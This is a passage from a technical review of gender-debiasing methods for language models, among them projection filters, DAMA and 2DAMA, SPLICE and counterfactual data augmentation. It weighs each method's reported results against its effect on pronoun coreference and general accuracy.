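Most of the weights come out close to zero. The stereotype occupies only 18 to 80 of the 256 to 1,024 coordinates, depending on the model. The plain filter deletes every coordinate the stereotype occupies. A second filter keeps a coordinate if its weight for factual gender is larger than its weight for stereotype.

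The next table shows the effect of filtering the last layer. The two middle columns give the average squared preference for 104 neutral nouns, such as "nurse", and 26 gendered ones, such as "queen". The average for neutral nouns should fall, while the average for gendered nouns should stay high. The last two columns come from GAP, a set of 8,908 passages in which the model had to fill in a hidden pronoun. The passage usually names the person the pronoun refers to.

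| Model | Filter | Neutral nouns | Gendered nouns | Male pronouns correct | Female pronouns correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | None | 0.504 | 6.177 | 75.2% | 71.2% |
| | Plain | 0.136 | 2.914 | 73.3% | 53.1% |
| | Keeps factual | 0.184 | 3.780 | 73.4% | 58.4% |
| BERT large | None | 0.099 | 1.363 | 81.6% | 78.1% |
| | Plain | 0.051 | 0.701 | 75.7% | 62.4% |
| | Keeps factual | 0.057 | 1.156 | 78.2% | 72.6% |
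| ELECTRA | None | 0.367 | 1.360 | 68.0% | 62.4% |
| | Plain | 0.124 | 0.100 | 73.1% | 28.0% |
| | Keeps factual | 0.186 | 0.901 | 75.7% | 64.2% |

This is good evidence that removing stereotypes carelessly can damage pronoun agreement, and that the damage mostly affects women. ELECTRA's accuracy on female pronouns dropped by more than half while its accuracy on male ones rose, which suggests that it had started to write "he" by default. Zhao and Gordon's bound implies that the two accuracies add up to no more than about 100% if a model can't detect gender at all. ELECTRA's added up to 130% before filtering and 101% after.

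Retaining the factual coordinates restored all of ELECTRA's lost accuracy and left it slightly more accurate than the original on both pronouns. Limisiewicz and Mareček suggest that stereotypes had been interfering with the original model's predictions. BERT large recovered only part of its lost accuracy, and BERT base recovered little, remaining nearly 13 points below the original on female pronouns. In all three models, the filter that retained these coordinates also left more stereotypical bias than the filter that did not.

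The number of filtered layers affects the results in ways that are hard to explain. With four layers filtered instead of one, the version of BERT large that keeps factual gender got 79.4% of the female pronouns right, better than the original model. With the plain filter, filtering two layers did less harm than filtering one. There are no error estimates, so small differences may not be meaningful.

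GAP is closer to a test of coreference than perplexity is, but it still measures whether the model produces a pronoun of the right gender, not whether it identifies the person the pronoun refers to. General ability also fell in two of the models. With the better filter, ELECTRA's accuracy at filling in hidden words of all kinds dropped from 49.9% to 43.4%.

### Changing the weights of Llama

The same researchers later moved to larger models that generate text. Their method DAMA edits a model's weights instead of its vectors, so the change is permanent and adds no computation when the model runs. It multiplies the weights of some upper-middle layers by a projection that removes the association between professions and gendered pronouns. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz and colleagues combined DAMA with LEACE and added a way to preserve factual gender information. They called the full method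 2DAMA.

2DAMA uses prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because", with 219 professions to provide the stereotype signal and 13 pairs such as king/queen to provide the factual gender signal. It then finds the directions in each layer that correlate with either signal, and compares how much of each direction's variance is associated with each signal.

2DAMA keeps a direction if the stereotype's share is below a threshold *t*, so a higher threshold protects more factual gender and removes less stereotype. The main experiments use a low value, 0.05. This rule comes from the caption of the figure that shows the threshold, and the translation results below agree with it. One sentence in the paper reads as if 2DAMA did the opposite and deleted the directions most closely tied to factual gender, but that would defeat the method's purpose.

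Limisiewicz and colleagues also prove that, under two assumptions, LEACE can erase a stereotype without affecting factual gender at all. The first assumption is that the two signals are independent once the vector is known, and the second is that they correlate with the vector through perpendicular sets of directions. They admit that the first is unlikely to hold in a real model, which is why 2DAMA uses a threshold and gives up the guarantee. The proof relies only on the second, which also needs correcting because the directions must be perpendicular after whitening.

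In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the signals for stereotype and factual gender are far from separate. In each edited layer, 2DAMA deleted between 304 and 782 directions and kept 12 to 22. It deletes hundreds where LEACE would delete one for a yes-or-no label, because its signals are whole vectors. The deletions removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotype, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

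In the table below, the stereotype and factual columns are the slopes *a_s* and *a_f* introduced earlier, which measure how strongly each kind of gender moves the model's choice between "he" and "she". The WinoBias gap is the difference in accuracy between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences. ARC is a set of school science questions, split into easy (E) and challenge (C) questions. The paper labels the scores around 70 "C" and those around 42 "E", but models do better on the easy questions, so the labels are almost certainly swapped. The table uses the corrected labels.

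| Model | Version | Stereotype | Factual | WinoBias gap | Perplexity | ARC easy | ARC challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 0.234 | 0.311 | 33.6 | 21.28 | 70.2 | 42.5 |
| | DAMA | 0.144 | 0.205 | 27.3 | 21.51 | 69.8 | 42.8 |
| | DAMA + LEACE | 0.118 | 0.171 | 22.9 | 23.81 | 68.3 | 41.2 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 22.9 | 23.66 | 67.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | Original | 0.244 | 0.322 | 35.0 | 19.68 | 72.6 | 46.8 |
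| | DAMA | 0.099 | 0.160 | 26.4 | 18.94 | 71.6 | 45.0 |
| | DAMA + LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 | 26.5 | 19.67 | 71.3 | 46.4 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 27.0 | 19.90 | 71.2 | 46.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 0.262 | 0.333 | 36.8 | – | 67.1 | 39.9 |
| | DAMA | 0.069 | 0.090 | 20.3 | – | 64.6 | 38.1 |
| | DAMA + LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 | 18.8 | – | 63.0 | 39.8 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 18.7 | – | 63.5 | 37.9 |

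On Llama 3, 2DAMA keeps more than twice as much factual gender signal as DAMA (0.209 against 0.090), but it also leaves twice as much stereotype signal (0.140 against 0.069). DAMA cuts both signals by about 73%, while 2DAMA cuts stereotype by 47% and factual gender by 37%. Much of 2DAMA's improvement in keeping factual gender therefore comes from removing less of both signals.

At full strength on Llama 3, DAMA + LEACE removes 68% of the stereotype and 53% of the factual gender. If both effects shrink in proportion, a weaker edit that cut stereotype by 47%, as 2DAMA does, would leave a factual slope of about 0.21, the same as 2DAMA. This assumption is rough, but 2DAMA's protection for factual gender doesn't seem to have achieved anything on Llama 3 that a weaker edit wouldn't. For Llama 2 13B, the same calculation gives 0.18, and 2DAMA reached 0.206, so the protection did help there. On Llama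 2 7B, the difference is negligible.

2DAMA has another advantage over DAMA on Llama 3. DAMA increased the model's general lean towards "he" from 0.082 to 0.144, while 2DAMA reduced it to 0.051.

Limisiewicz and colleagues consider the loss of general ability insignificant. This is fair for Llama 2 13B, but the perplexity of Llama 2 7B rose by 11%, more than twice the percentage increase that exact symmetry for gender caused in GPT-2. They give no perplexity for Llama 3 because its different vocabulary would make the figure incomparable with the others. Comparing Llama 3 before and after editing would still have been useful.

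The smaller WinoBias gaps are hard to interpret because the paper gives no absolute coreference accuracies. On Llama 3, accuracy on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences could have gone from, say, 80% and 43% to 71% and 52%, a clear success, or to 55% and 36%, which is worse on both. Either change would shrink the gap from 37 points to 19. Even the full accuracies wouldn't show whether the model could still use a pronoun's gender when the sentence requires it.

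The translation experiments are more informative about that. They use WinoMT, in which a program translates English sentences about two people into languages where the word for a profession has to show gender. If the text calls a doctor "she", the German should be "Ärztin", not "Arzt". The program has to link the pronoun to the correct profession and translate that profession with the pronoun's gender.

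In Czech, the unedited translation model was 2.1 F1 points better on men than on women. The difference grew to 17.7 points after DAMA + LEACE. With 2DAMA it was 14.6 points at the usual threshold of 0.05 and 7.2 points at a threshold of 1, so protecting more factual gender clearly helped. In German, the difference went from 3.7 to 10.0 points with DAMA + LEACE and back to 3.3 with 2DAMA, but the higher threshold overcorrected, leaving the model 10.1 points better on women. These are again only differences between groups, so the total number of errors could have risen or fallen.

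### Erasing one signal while preserving another

A more direct approach is to require the projection to preserve what matters. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to LEACE. If *z* is the signal to erase and *y* the one to keep, their projection *P* has to satisfy

*PΣ_xz* = 0 and *PΣ_xy* = *Σ_xy*

where *Σ_xz* is the covariance between the vectors and *z*. The first condition is the same as in LEACE and hides *z* from every linear classifier. The second leaves the covariance with *y* unchanged. They call the method SPLICE, and later work calls it SPLINCE.

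Suppose that, after whitening, stereotype lies along (1, 0) and factual gender along (1, 1). LEACE deletes the first coordinate, which turns (1, 1) into (0, 1) and loses part of the factual signal. SPLICE splits each vector into a multiple of (1, 0) and a multiple of (1, 1) and deletes only the first part, which leaves the factual direction (1, 1) unchanged.

Preserving factual gender this way moves other vectors. For instance, (0, 1) is (1, 1) minus (1, 0), so SPLICE turns it into (1, 1). The distortion grows as the two signals get closer. If factual gender lay along (1, 0.1), the same vector (0, 1) would become (10, 1), and if the two directions coincided, there would be no solution. This could be a serious limitation, since Veloso and Schütze found that largely the same components of a model carry both kinds of gender. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method can distort vectors.

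They also prove that SPLICE retains no more linear information than LEACE. A new linear classifier trained on the edited vectors, with no penalty on the size of its weights, makes the same predictions after either method. The methods differ when the rest of the network stays frozen, as it normally does with a large language model, because the frozen part relies on factual gender being in a particular place, and SPLICE leaves it there.

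They tested this on the final layer of three Llama models, using profession prompts similar to those of Limisiewicz and colleagues. Each number below is the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" are multiplied when a profession's score rises by one, so 1 means no effect.

| Model | Method | Stereotype | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
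| | SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Original | 3.84 | 20.2 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 |
| | SPLICE | 0.81 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods remove the stereotype and slightly reverse it. SPLICE keeps far more factual gender than LEACE and removes the stereotype at least as thoroughly, so this time a gentler edit doesn't explain the improvement. I find this more convincing than the results for 2DAMA. Holstege and colleagues say that SPLICE preserves or increases the factual effect, but on Llama 3 the effect fell by almost a third. In both Llama 2 models it rose by more than half, so keeping a covariance constant doesn't keep the model's behaviour constant.

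The paper also reports accuracy on WinoBias, which most papers on debiasing language models omit. The model read a sentence followed by "He refers to" or "She refers to" and had to name the profession the pronoun referred to. SPLICE raised accuracy more than the other projections did in two of the three models, and the improvement was largest on anti-stereotypical sentences. So a projection can both reduce bias and improve coreference, at least on this test.

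In this experiment, SPLICE erased whether a sentence was pro-stereotypical, rather than gender itself, and preserved the covariance with the correct profession, using 792 labelled sentences. The 792 test sentences have the same format and 40 professions, so the edit may be partly specific to WinoBias. Accuracy also fell as the researchers edited more layers of Llama 2 7B. Because all the sentences contain two professions, nobody has shown that SPLICE would preserve the link between "she" and a name like "Mary".

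A linear guarantee can have little effect on bias in practice. On another dataset, Holstege and colleagues used LEACE and SPLICE to erase gender from a classifier that predicts which of 28 professions a person has from a short biography. Accuracy barely changed with either method, but the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell only from 14.2 points to about 12.

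### What perfect erasure would cost

A stricter goal is to make the edited vectors statistically independent of the erased trait, so that no method could recover it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much other information can survive such erasure and constructs a function that preserves this maximum. The function assumes that the vectors take a finite number of values with a known distribution. According to the paper, this distribution may be hard to estimate from little data.

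For gender, the basic limit is easy to derive. Let *S* be the stereotype attached to a profession, *F* the gender that the text states, and *X′* the edited vector. If *X′* is independent of *S*, then

*I*(*X′*; *F*) ≤ *H*(*F* | *S*)

The left side is the information the vector carries about factual gender. The right side is the uncertainty about factual gender that remains for someone who knows the stereotype. The inequality holds because *X′* can't share with *F* any information that *S* already provides.

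A vector that records that someone is a woman is also evidence that she has a stereotypically female job, because many women do. Erasing the stereotype perfectly therefore also removes information about who is actually a man or a woman. Suppose men and women are equally common in some text, and 90% of the people in it have the gender that goes with their profession's stereotype. A vector could otherwise carry one full bit about factual gender, but if it must carry no information about the stereotype, the maximum is about 0.47 bits, a loss of more than half.

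This suggests that perfect erasure is the wrong goal for coreference. The problem with "The nurse said that" is that the model guesses a gender the text hasn't stated. It doesn't matter if the stated gender of other nurses correlates with a stereotype. Linear methods can avoid some of the harm to coreference because they only require zero covariance, but they also guarantee less.

### Hiring decisions

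A simple projection can work very well for tasks that don't need gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job candidates whose names suggested different races and genders. The models showed little bias when given simple prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompts also contained realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently favoring Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

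Their remedy uses a direction for race and one for gender in each layer. To get the gender direction *u*, they subtract the average vector for one group from the average for the other and divide each number by its standard deviation. They then change each vector *v* to

*v′* = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

where *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. This gives every vector the same component along *u*, as the projection for "he" and "she" did, but sets it to the midpoint instead of zero. If men average 3 and women average 1, everyone gets 2. Setting the component to zero worked for some models in early trials but badly damaged Gemma 3, an open model from Google whose internal vectors are unusually large.

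This doesn't hide gender from all linear classifiers. Dividing by the standard deviations tilts *u* away from the line between the two averages, so some of the difference between them can remain. Even so, in the four open models that Karvonen and Marks edited, the hiring gaps typically fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was the name of a college, even though they found the directions with a separate, artificial set of prompts.

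They measured the effect on general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects. Gemma 3 12B lost the most, falling 3.71 percentage points from 73.19%. The other three models started between 75% and 80%. Gemma 3 27B lost 1.11 points, Gemma 2 27B lost 0.48 and Mistral Small 24B lost 0.10.

For three of the models this loss is small. But MMLU questions seldom depend on whether a pronoun is "he" or "she", so the scores are weak evidence about coreference. Karvonen and Marks didn't test pronouns. They state that they want to stop gender from influencing decisions, without necessarily erasing the concept from the model, but their edit applies to every token in every layer, including the pronouns. This is harmless if a résumé mentions only one person, but it might make "she" harder to resolve if a reference letter says that Mary took over a project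 from John and that she rescued it.

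## Experiments that train on gender-swapped text and score coreference

Researchers can also debias a system by changing its training text rather than its design. Several studies scored coreference before and after this change, which more directly tests whether debiasing harms pronoun resolution than perplexity or regard scores do. Most of the reported losses are small, but their size depends heavily on how each method treats names.

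### Encouraging symmetry through the training text

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, call this approach counterfactual data augmentation. For every training example, a program adds a copy in which it has replaced each gendered word with its partner. The correct answer stays the same. If *D* contains texts *x* with correct answers *y*, and *c* is the swap, the new training set is

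*D* ∪ {(*c*(*x*), *y*) : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *D*}

In coreference resolution, *y* records which expressions refer to the same person. Suppose a training text links "he" to "the doctor" in "The doctor ran because he was late". The gender-swapped copy links "she" to "the doctor". Once both versions are equally common, the pronoun's gender doesn't help the system predict whether the pronoun refers to "the doctor".

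A language model learns from the text alone, without separate answers. Let *P* stand for probabilities in the original collection and *g* for the swap, as before. In the enlarged collection, a text *t* has probability ½[*P*(*t*) + *P*(*gt*)], which is the same for *t* and *gt*. The probability of a next word *w* after a context *x* is then

[*P*(*x*)*P*(*w* | *x*) + *P*(*gx*)*P*(*gw* | *gx*)] / [*P*(*x*) + *P*(*gx*)]

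This is the equi-tuning average with more weight on the more common context. If "The man said that" is three times as common as "The woman said that", the earlier invented numbers give the matching pronoun a probability of 0.575 instead of 0.55. A model that reproduced these statistics perfectly would be exactly equivariant.

Real models don't reproduce the statistics of their training data perfectly. Training stops early, rare contexts have little influence on it, and nothing constrains how the model handles text unlike its training data. Training on gender-swapped text therefore pushes a model towards treating the genders symmetrically, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

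Swapping pronouns but not names also pushes the model towards the same mistakes. It makes "he" and "she" equally common after "John said that", just as EquiGPT2 must. The result is worse in labelled coreference data. "John phoned Mary because she was late" is copied as "John phoned Mary because he was late", but the label still links the pronoun to Mary. A system trained on many such copies would learn to ignore gender agreement.

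### Hiding the names

Zhao and colleagues avoided these false labels by using a program to replace each name with a code that stayed the same throughout a document. "John went to his house" became "E1 went to his house", and swapping the gender then produced "E1 went to her house", which contains no contradiction.

To find the gendered words, they showed crowdworkers every distinct expression marked in the OntoNotes development texts and asked them to rewrite the gendered ones for the other gender. They compared the originals with the rewrites to get rules such as "mother" to "father". When a word had several rewrites, they kept the most frequent one, except for "her", which they changed to "him" or "his" depending on its part of speech.

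The swapped text corrects both the shortage of women in OntoNotes and a second imbalance, in which expressions that refer to men are more than twice as likely to contain a job title as those that refer to women. Zhao and colleagues also gave the neural system the word vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had debiased. The table gives F1 scores on the development texts, with the WinoBias results split into pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences.

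| Neural system | OntoNotes | Type 1, pro | Type 1, anti | Type 2, pro | Type 2, anti |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7 | 76.0 | 49.4 | 88.7 | 75.2 |
| Names hidden | 66.4 | 73.5 | 51.2 | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| Names hidden, debiased vectors | 66.5 | 67.2 | 59.3 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| Names hidden, swapped text | 66.2 | 65.1 | 59.2 | 86.5 | 83.7 |
| All three | 66.3 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 81.3 | 83.4 |

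With all three changes, the Type 1 gap fell from 26.6 points to 1.1. The average stayed at about 63 because the system gained about as much on anti-stereotypical sentences as it lost on pro-stereotypical ones. The OntoNotes score fell by 1.4 points, of which hiding the names accounts for 1.3. Adding the swapped text lowered the score by another 0.2.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that they removed the bias without significantly affecting performance on either test. The results on the separate test set mostly support this. The neural system's OntoNotes score fell from 67.2 to 66.5, and its Type 1 average didn't change. But its Type 2 average fell from about 83 to 78, which they don't discuss. Grammar is enough to resolve those sentences, so losing a stereotype shouldn't have made them harder. They ran each system only once, and the feature-based system improved by more than 6 points on the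 same sentences, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

Training on swapped text reduced bias less in the feature-based system. With the names hidden, it reduced the Type 1 gap only from 9.1 points to 7.7. Balancing the masculine and feminine counts in the system's dictionary of word statistics cut the gap to 0.2. A system can keep stereotypes it gets from an outside resource even when its training text is balanced.

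These scores are little evidence of how well the systems handle names. The hidden-name score of 66.4 also appears in the comparison of original and gender-reversed texts, where all names are hidden, so Zhao and colleagues apparently tested the retrained systems on text without names, where a system never has to link "she" to "Mary". *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) makes a related objection to hiding names, which is that text in actual use still contains them, along with their gender associations.

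### Exempting words that refer to a named person

Lu and colleagues kept the names and changed what the program swaps. It uses a hand-picked list of pairs, such as actor/actress and king/queen, with two further rules:

- "Her" becomes "him" if it is an object and "his" if it is a possessive.
- A gendered word stays as it is if it refers to the same person as a proper name.

The rule for names keeps "Queen Elizabeth" from becoming "King Elizabeth". It also leaves "she" unchanged in "John phoned Mary because she was late". "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" contains no name, so "she" becomes "he".

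This is an early relaxation of the symmetry, four years before R-EquiLM. Lu and colleagues introduced it because they expected unsound copies to make the trained system less accurate. Their exemption is more selective than the one in R-EquiGPT2, which exempts "she" everywhere. They exempt "she" when it refers to Mary but not when it refers to the nurse. They could make this distinction because human annotators had already marked the coreference links in OntoNotes. For unannotated text, a program would have to resolve the pronouns before deciding which ones to swap.

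The rule can still produce misleading copies when a sentence mentions both a named and an unnamed person. "John told the nurse that she was late" becomes "John told the nurse that he was late", with "he" still linked to the nurse. "He" could mean the nurse, but most people would probably take it to mean John, because the swap removed the gender cue that pointed to the nurse.

Lu and colleagues measured bias in two neural coreference systems, including the one Zhao and colleagues used. They put occupations into 20 templates such as "The [occupation] ran because he was late". They compared each system's internal score for linking the occupation to "he" with its score for linking it to "she", and averaged the size of the difference over occupations.

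| System | Debiasing | OntoNotes F1 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Zhao and colleagues | None | 67.2 | 3.00 |
| | Swapped text | 67.4 | 1.03 |
| | Debiased vectors | 67.1 | 2.03 |
| | Both | 67.1 | 0.51 |
| Second system | None | 69.1 | 2.95 |
| | Swapped text | 69.0 | 0.93 |
| | Vectors debiased before training | 68.8 | 2.50 |
| | Vectors debiased after training | 66.0 | 0.90 |
| | Swapped text, vectors debiased before training | 68.5 | 0.72 |
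| | Swapped text, vectors debiased after training | 66.1 | 2.03 |

Training on gender-swapped text removed about two thirds of the bias in both systems and changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. After training, deleting the gender direction from the second system's word vectors removed about as much bias but lowered accuracy by 3 points, presumably because the rest of the network had come to depend on those vectors. Combining that deletion with training on swapped text overcorrected, leaving a bias of 2.03 in favor of women.

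Lu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used the same neural system, which initially scored 67.2. With swapped text and debiased vectors, it scored 67.1 in Lu and colleagues' experiment and 66.5 in Zhao and colleagues'. That fits the idea that hiding the names caused most of the loss, although the difference is small and the set-ups weren't identical.

Each of the bias templates contains only one person, so a lower bias score doesn't show that the system chooses better between two people. The list of swapped pairs also includes manager/manageress, so "The manager said he was late" becomes "The manageress said she was late", which doesn't associate "manager" with women. Rudinger and colleagues had found that none of the three systems they tested linked a female pronoun to "manager". The templates don't include "manager" as an occupation, so the bias score couldn't have detected this problem.

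Lu and colleagues also tried the swap without the exemption for named people, but only on a small language model.

| Language model | Perplexity | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.39 | 0.054 |
| Swapped text, named people exempt | 84.03 | 0.029 |
| Swapped text, no exemption | 83.63 | 0.008 |
| Vectors debiased after training | 1128.15 | 0.015 |

The exemption left more than half of the bias in place, probably because the text comes from Wikipedia, much of which is about named people. It didn't improve perplexity either. Lu and colleagues suspect this was due to chance, since only about 7,600 of the 36,718 sentences contain a gendered word. They didn't repeat the comparison on coreference, where the exemption should matter most, so their results don't establish how much accuracy it saves.

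### Pairing the names

In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) argue that exempting named people from swapping could reinforce stereotypes. If a text calls Tom "a successful and powerful executive" and refers to him as "he", the copy is identical to the original, and the model trains on the association twice. "Reinforce" may be too strong, since the rest of the collection is also doubled, but the copy does nothing to weaken the association.

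They swap the names instead. From US Social Security records, they took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender and paired them one to one. An algorithm chose the pairs to be as similar as possible in two respects:

- **How common the names are.** If "James" became "Sybil", a rare name would suddenly appear in a great many masculine contexts, and the model could treat it as one more male name.
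- **How strongly each name indicates gender.** If "Taylor" became "John", texts about women called Taylor would end up with a man's name and the wrong pronouns.

Some names, such as "Rose" and "Mark", are also ordinary words, so the program first checks whether the word is used as a name in the sentence.

When the swap list includes names, "John phoned Mary because she was late" becomes something like "Mary phoned John because he was late", and the label remains correct without an exemption. With this kind of pairing, exact symmetry does not harm coreference. Swapping names can still make statements about real people false, but coreference mainly depends on names and pronouns matching.

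Hall Maudslay and colleagues also replace text instead of duplicating it. Duplication gives a collection unnatural statistics, because almost every word then occurs an even number of times. They swap each document in full with probability one half, which keeps each document consistent.

One study of gender-swapped text tested word vectors rather than coreference, but one of its tests is still relevant because it checks whether the vectors preserve factual gender, using analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". On Wikipedia, the untreated vectors got 8.7% of these wrong, compared with 18.8% for the best variant of Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection. On a collection of news text, the error rates were 9.3% and 27.1%. Vectors trained on swapped text made fewer errors than the untreated ones, though on Wikipedia the improvement wasn't always statistically significant. Swapping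 seems to preserve the difference between "nephew" and "niece" better than projection does.

Training on gender-swapped text with paired names didn't remove all traces of stereotype. Words that had leaned male or female before debiasing formed much less distinct clusters, but on Wikipedia a classifier could still tell with 88.9% accuracy which way they had leaned.

### Languages that mark gender on many words

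The English phrase "the skilled engineer" can refer to a man or a woman, but changing the gender in Spanish means changing every word, from *el ingeniero experto* to *la ingeniera experta*. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) show the effect of swapping only the noun. They trained language models on Spanish Wikipedia text and compared the probabilities of sentences that begin with different phrases.

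When trained on the original text, the model assigned *El ingeniero bueno* ("the good engineer") about 100 times the probability of the ungrammatical *El ingeniera bueno*. When trained on text with swapped nouns, it assigned the ungrammatical phrase about twice the probability of the correct one.

Their own method works in four steps:

1. It analyses the sentence's grammar, including which words depend on which.
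2. It changes the gender of one noun that refers to a person.
3. A statistical model of agreement works out which other words must change.
4. Another model produces the new forms of those words.

With this method, the correct phrase was about 150 times as probable as the ungrammatical one. The model's preference for the masculine *El ingeniero bueno* over the equally grammatical *La ingeniera buena* fell from a factor of about 41 to about 7. The method reduced the researchers' measure of stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5 across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. It produced the right word form about 90% of the time in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, excluding the noun it changed on purpose.

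Some of the remaining errors come from missing coreference information. In *él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("he is an engineer and a writer"), both nouns describe the same man, but the method may change only one of them. As with the exemption for named people, a good swap depends on knowing which words refer to the same person, which is what a coreference system has to learn. Zmigrod and colleagues couldn't add coreference links to their agreement model without making exact calculation impossible, and they didn't score coreference in any of the four languages.

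### Swapping text during pretraining

The coreference systems above learned from labelled examples, whereas Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, applied gender swapping earlier, during pretraining. They trained two language models, BERT Large and ALBERT Large, from scratch on Wikipedia text plus gender-swapped copies of the sentences that contained gendered words. They then froze the models and trained a small network on top of each to decide whether two expressions in OntoNotes corefer.

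They compared this with increasing dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and doesn't target gender. They measured bias on Winogender as the correlation between how readily a model links "she" to each profession and the share of women in that profession. A correlation of zero is ideal.

| Model | Version | Coreference F1 | Bias correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
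| BERT Large | Original | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| | More dropout | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| | Swapped text | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| ALBERT Large | Original | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| | More dropout | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| | Swapped text | 0.91 | 0.12 |

Training on gender-swapped text lowered accuracy by about one point in each model. For BERT, dropout reduced the bias more than swapping did but lowered accuracy by 5 points, so part of the reduction may reflect a weaker model. The bias correlations for the debiased models varied by 0.06 to 0.12 between training runs, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain.

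These results are more relevant to EquiGPT2 than those of Lu and colleagues, because the procedure Webster and colleagues describe changes no names and makes no exception for words that refer to a named person. For "Mary said that she was late", it would add the copy "Mary said that he was late", yet coreference scores hardly fell.

One reason may be that the models never came to treat men's and women's names alike. Webster and colleagues had BERT complete sentences such as "Maria studied [blank] at college" and counted how many of its suggestions depended significantly on gender. The count fell from 1.0 per template to 0.1 with gendered nouns like "the poetess", but only from 3.4 to 3.1 with names. The small network on top of BERT could therefore probably still use the gender of names to match them with pronouns. That network also learned from ordinary OntoNotes text, in which names and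 pronouns agree in gender.

In another experiment, Webster and colleagues replaced names beginning with A to M. The count for these names fell from 3.9 to 2.5 when the replacement had the same gender, to 2.6 when it had the opposite gender, and to 1.2 when its gender was random. Random replacement also reduced the count for names beginning with N to Z, from 2.5 to 2.0, which suggests that it weakened the general connection between names and gender. Random replacement is also the most likely to damage coreference, since half of the women referred to as "she" would get men's names. Webster and colleagues report no coreference scores for these models.

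Training only on the gender-swapped copies sometimes reversed the bias, so that the model associated professions with the opposite gender from the one in the original text.

### Forgetting caused by further training

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so many researchers instead train an existing model further on a small balanced collection of text. *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Fatemi, Xing et al., 2021) shows that this can do wide damage through catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier knowledge while it learns something new.

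The researchers collected Wikipedia sentences that mention professions and added gender-swapped copies, for a total of 6.1 gigabytes. They used this text to further train RoBERTa, which had originally learned from 160 gigabytes. In one version, they updated all of the model's weights. In the other, called GEEP, they froze the model, gave each of 303 professions a new vector with random starting values, and trained only those vectors.

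GEEP protects agreement between names and pronouns by design. A sentence like "John phoned Mary because she was late" contains none of the 303 professions, so the model processes it exactly as before. For the same reason, GEEP can't remove any bias that doesn't involve those professions.

The first three rows of the table show accuracy on pronoun resolution. The other rows show results on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes CoLA, which tests whether a model recognises grammatical sentences.

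| Test | RoBERTa | All weights updated | GEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender | 50.9 | 57.3 | 64.5 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 50.1 | 50.9 | 52.7 |
| Definite Pronoun Resolution | 50.8 | 51.1 | 53.6 |
| CoLA | 64.1 | 38.9 | 50.5 |
| GLUE average | 86.5 | 80.2 | 83.3 |

The original RoBERTa scored about 50% on coreference tests with two candidates, the same as guessing, so it had no coreference ability for debiasing to harm. Debiasing appears to improve coreference and damage everything else, but only the Winogender gains are convincing. The Winograd set has 273 sentences and the other small set 131, and scores from random guessing would vary by 3 or 4 points on sets of this size.

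Fatemi and colleagues also replaced the pronoun in the test with a blank and had the model choose which of the two nouns fits there. Because the input never contained "he" or "she", the scores can't show whether the model still used a pronoun's gender correctly, nor can they directly show that it relied less on stereotypes about the pronoun. Better evidence of reduced stereotyping comes from an experiment with BERT, in which the average difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" for the 303 professions fell from 0.44 to 0.16 with full training and to 0.13 with GEEP.

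As a control, Fatemi and colleagues updated all the weights on the same sentences without swapping anything, and the GLUE average still fell from 86.5 to 81.4. Swapping lowered it by another 1.2 points, so about four fifths of the total drop came from further training on a small, narrow collection of text.

Swapping mattered more with GEEP, where the average score fell from 85.1 to 83.3 and the CoLA score from 59.6 to 50.5. Fatemi and colleagues point to words missing from their list of pairs, such as "spinster". The program changed the pronouns around it but not the word itself. They found no grammar errors in a sample of 500 sentences and call such cases rare, so the missing words may not explain the whole loss.

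### Later studies

In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model prefers a meaningful completion to a meaningless one. Further training with plain gender swapping lowered this score from 79.87 to 68.41 for BERT and from 77.46 to 69.61 for GPT-2. They then had Llama 3 rewrite the swapped sentences with more natural context and discarded the 30% that the smaller model was most uncertain about. The scores recovered to 78.67 and 75.25, and bias fell slightly further.

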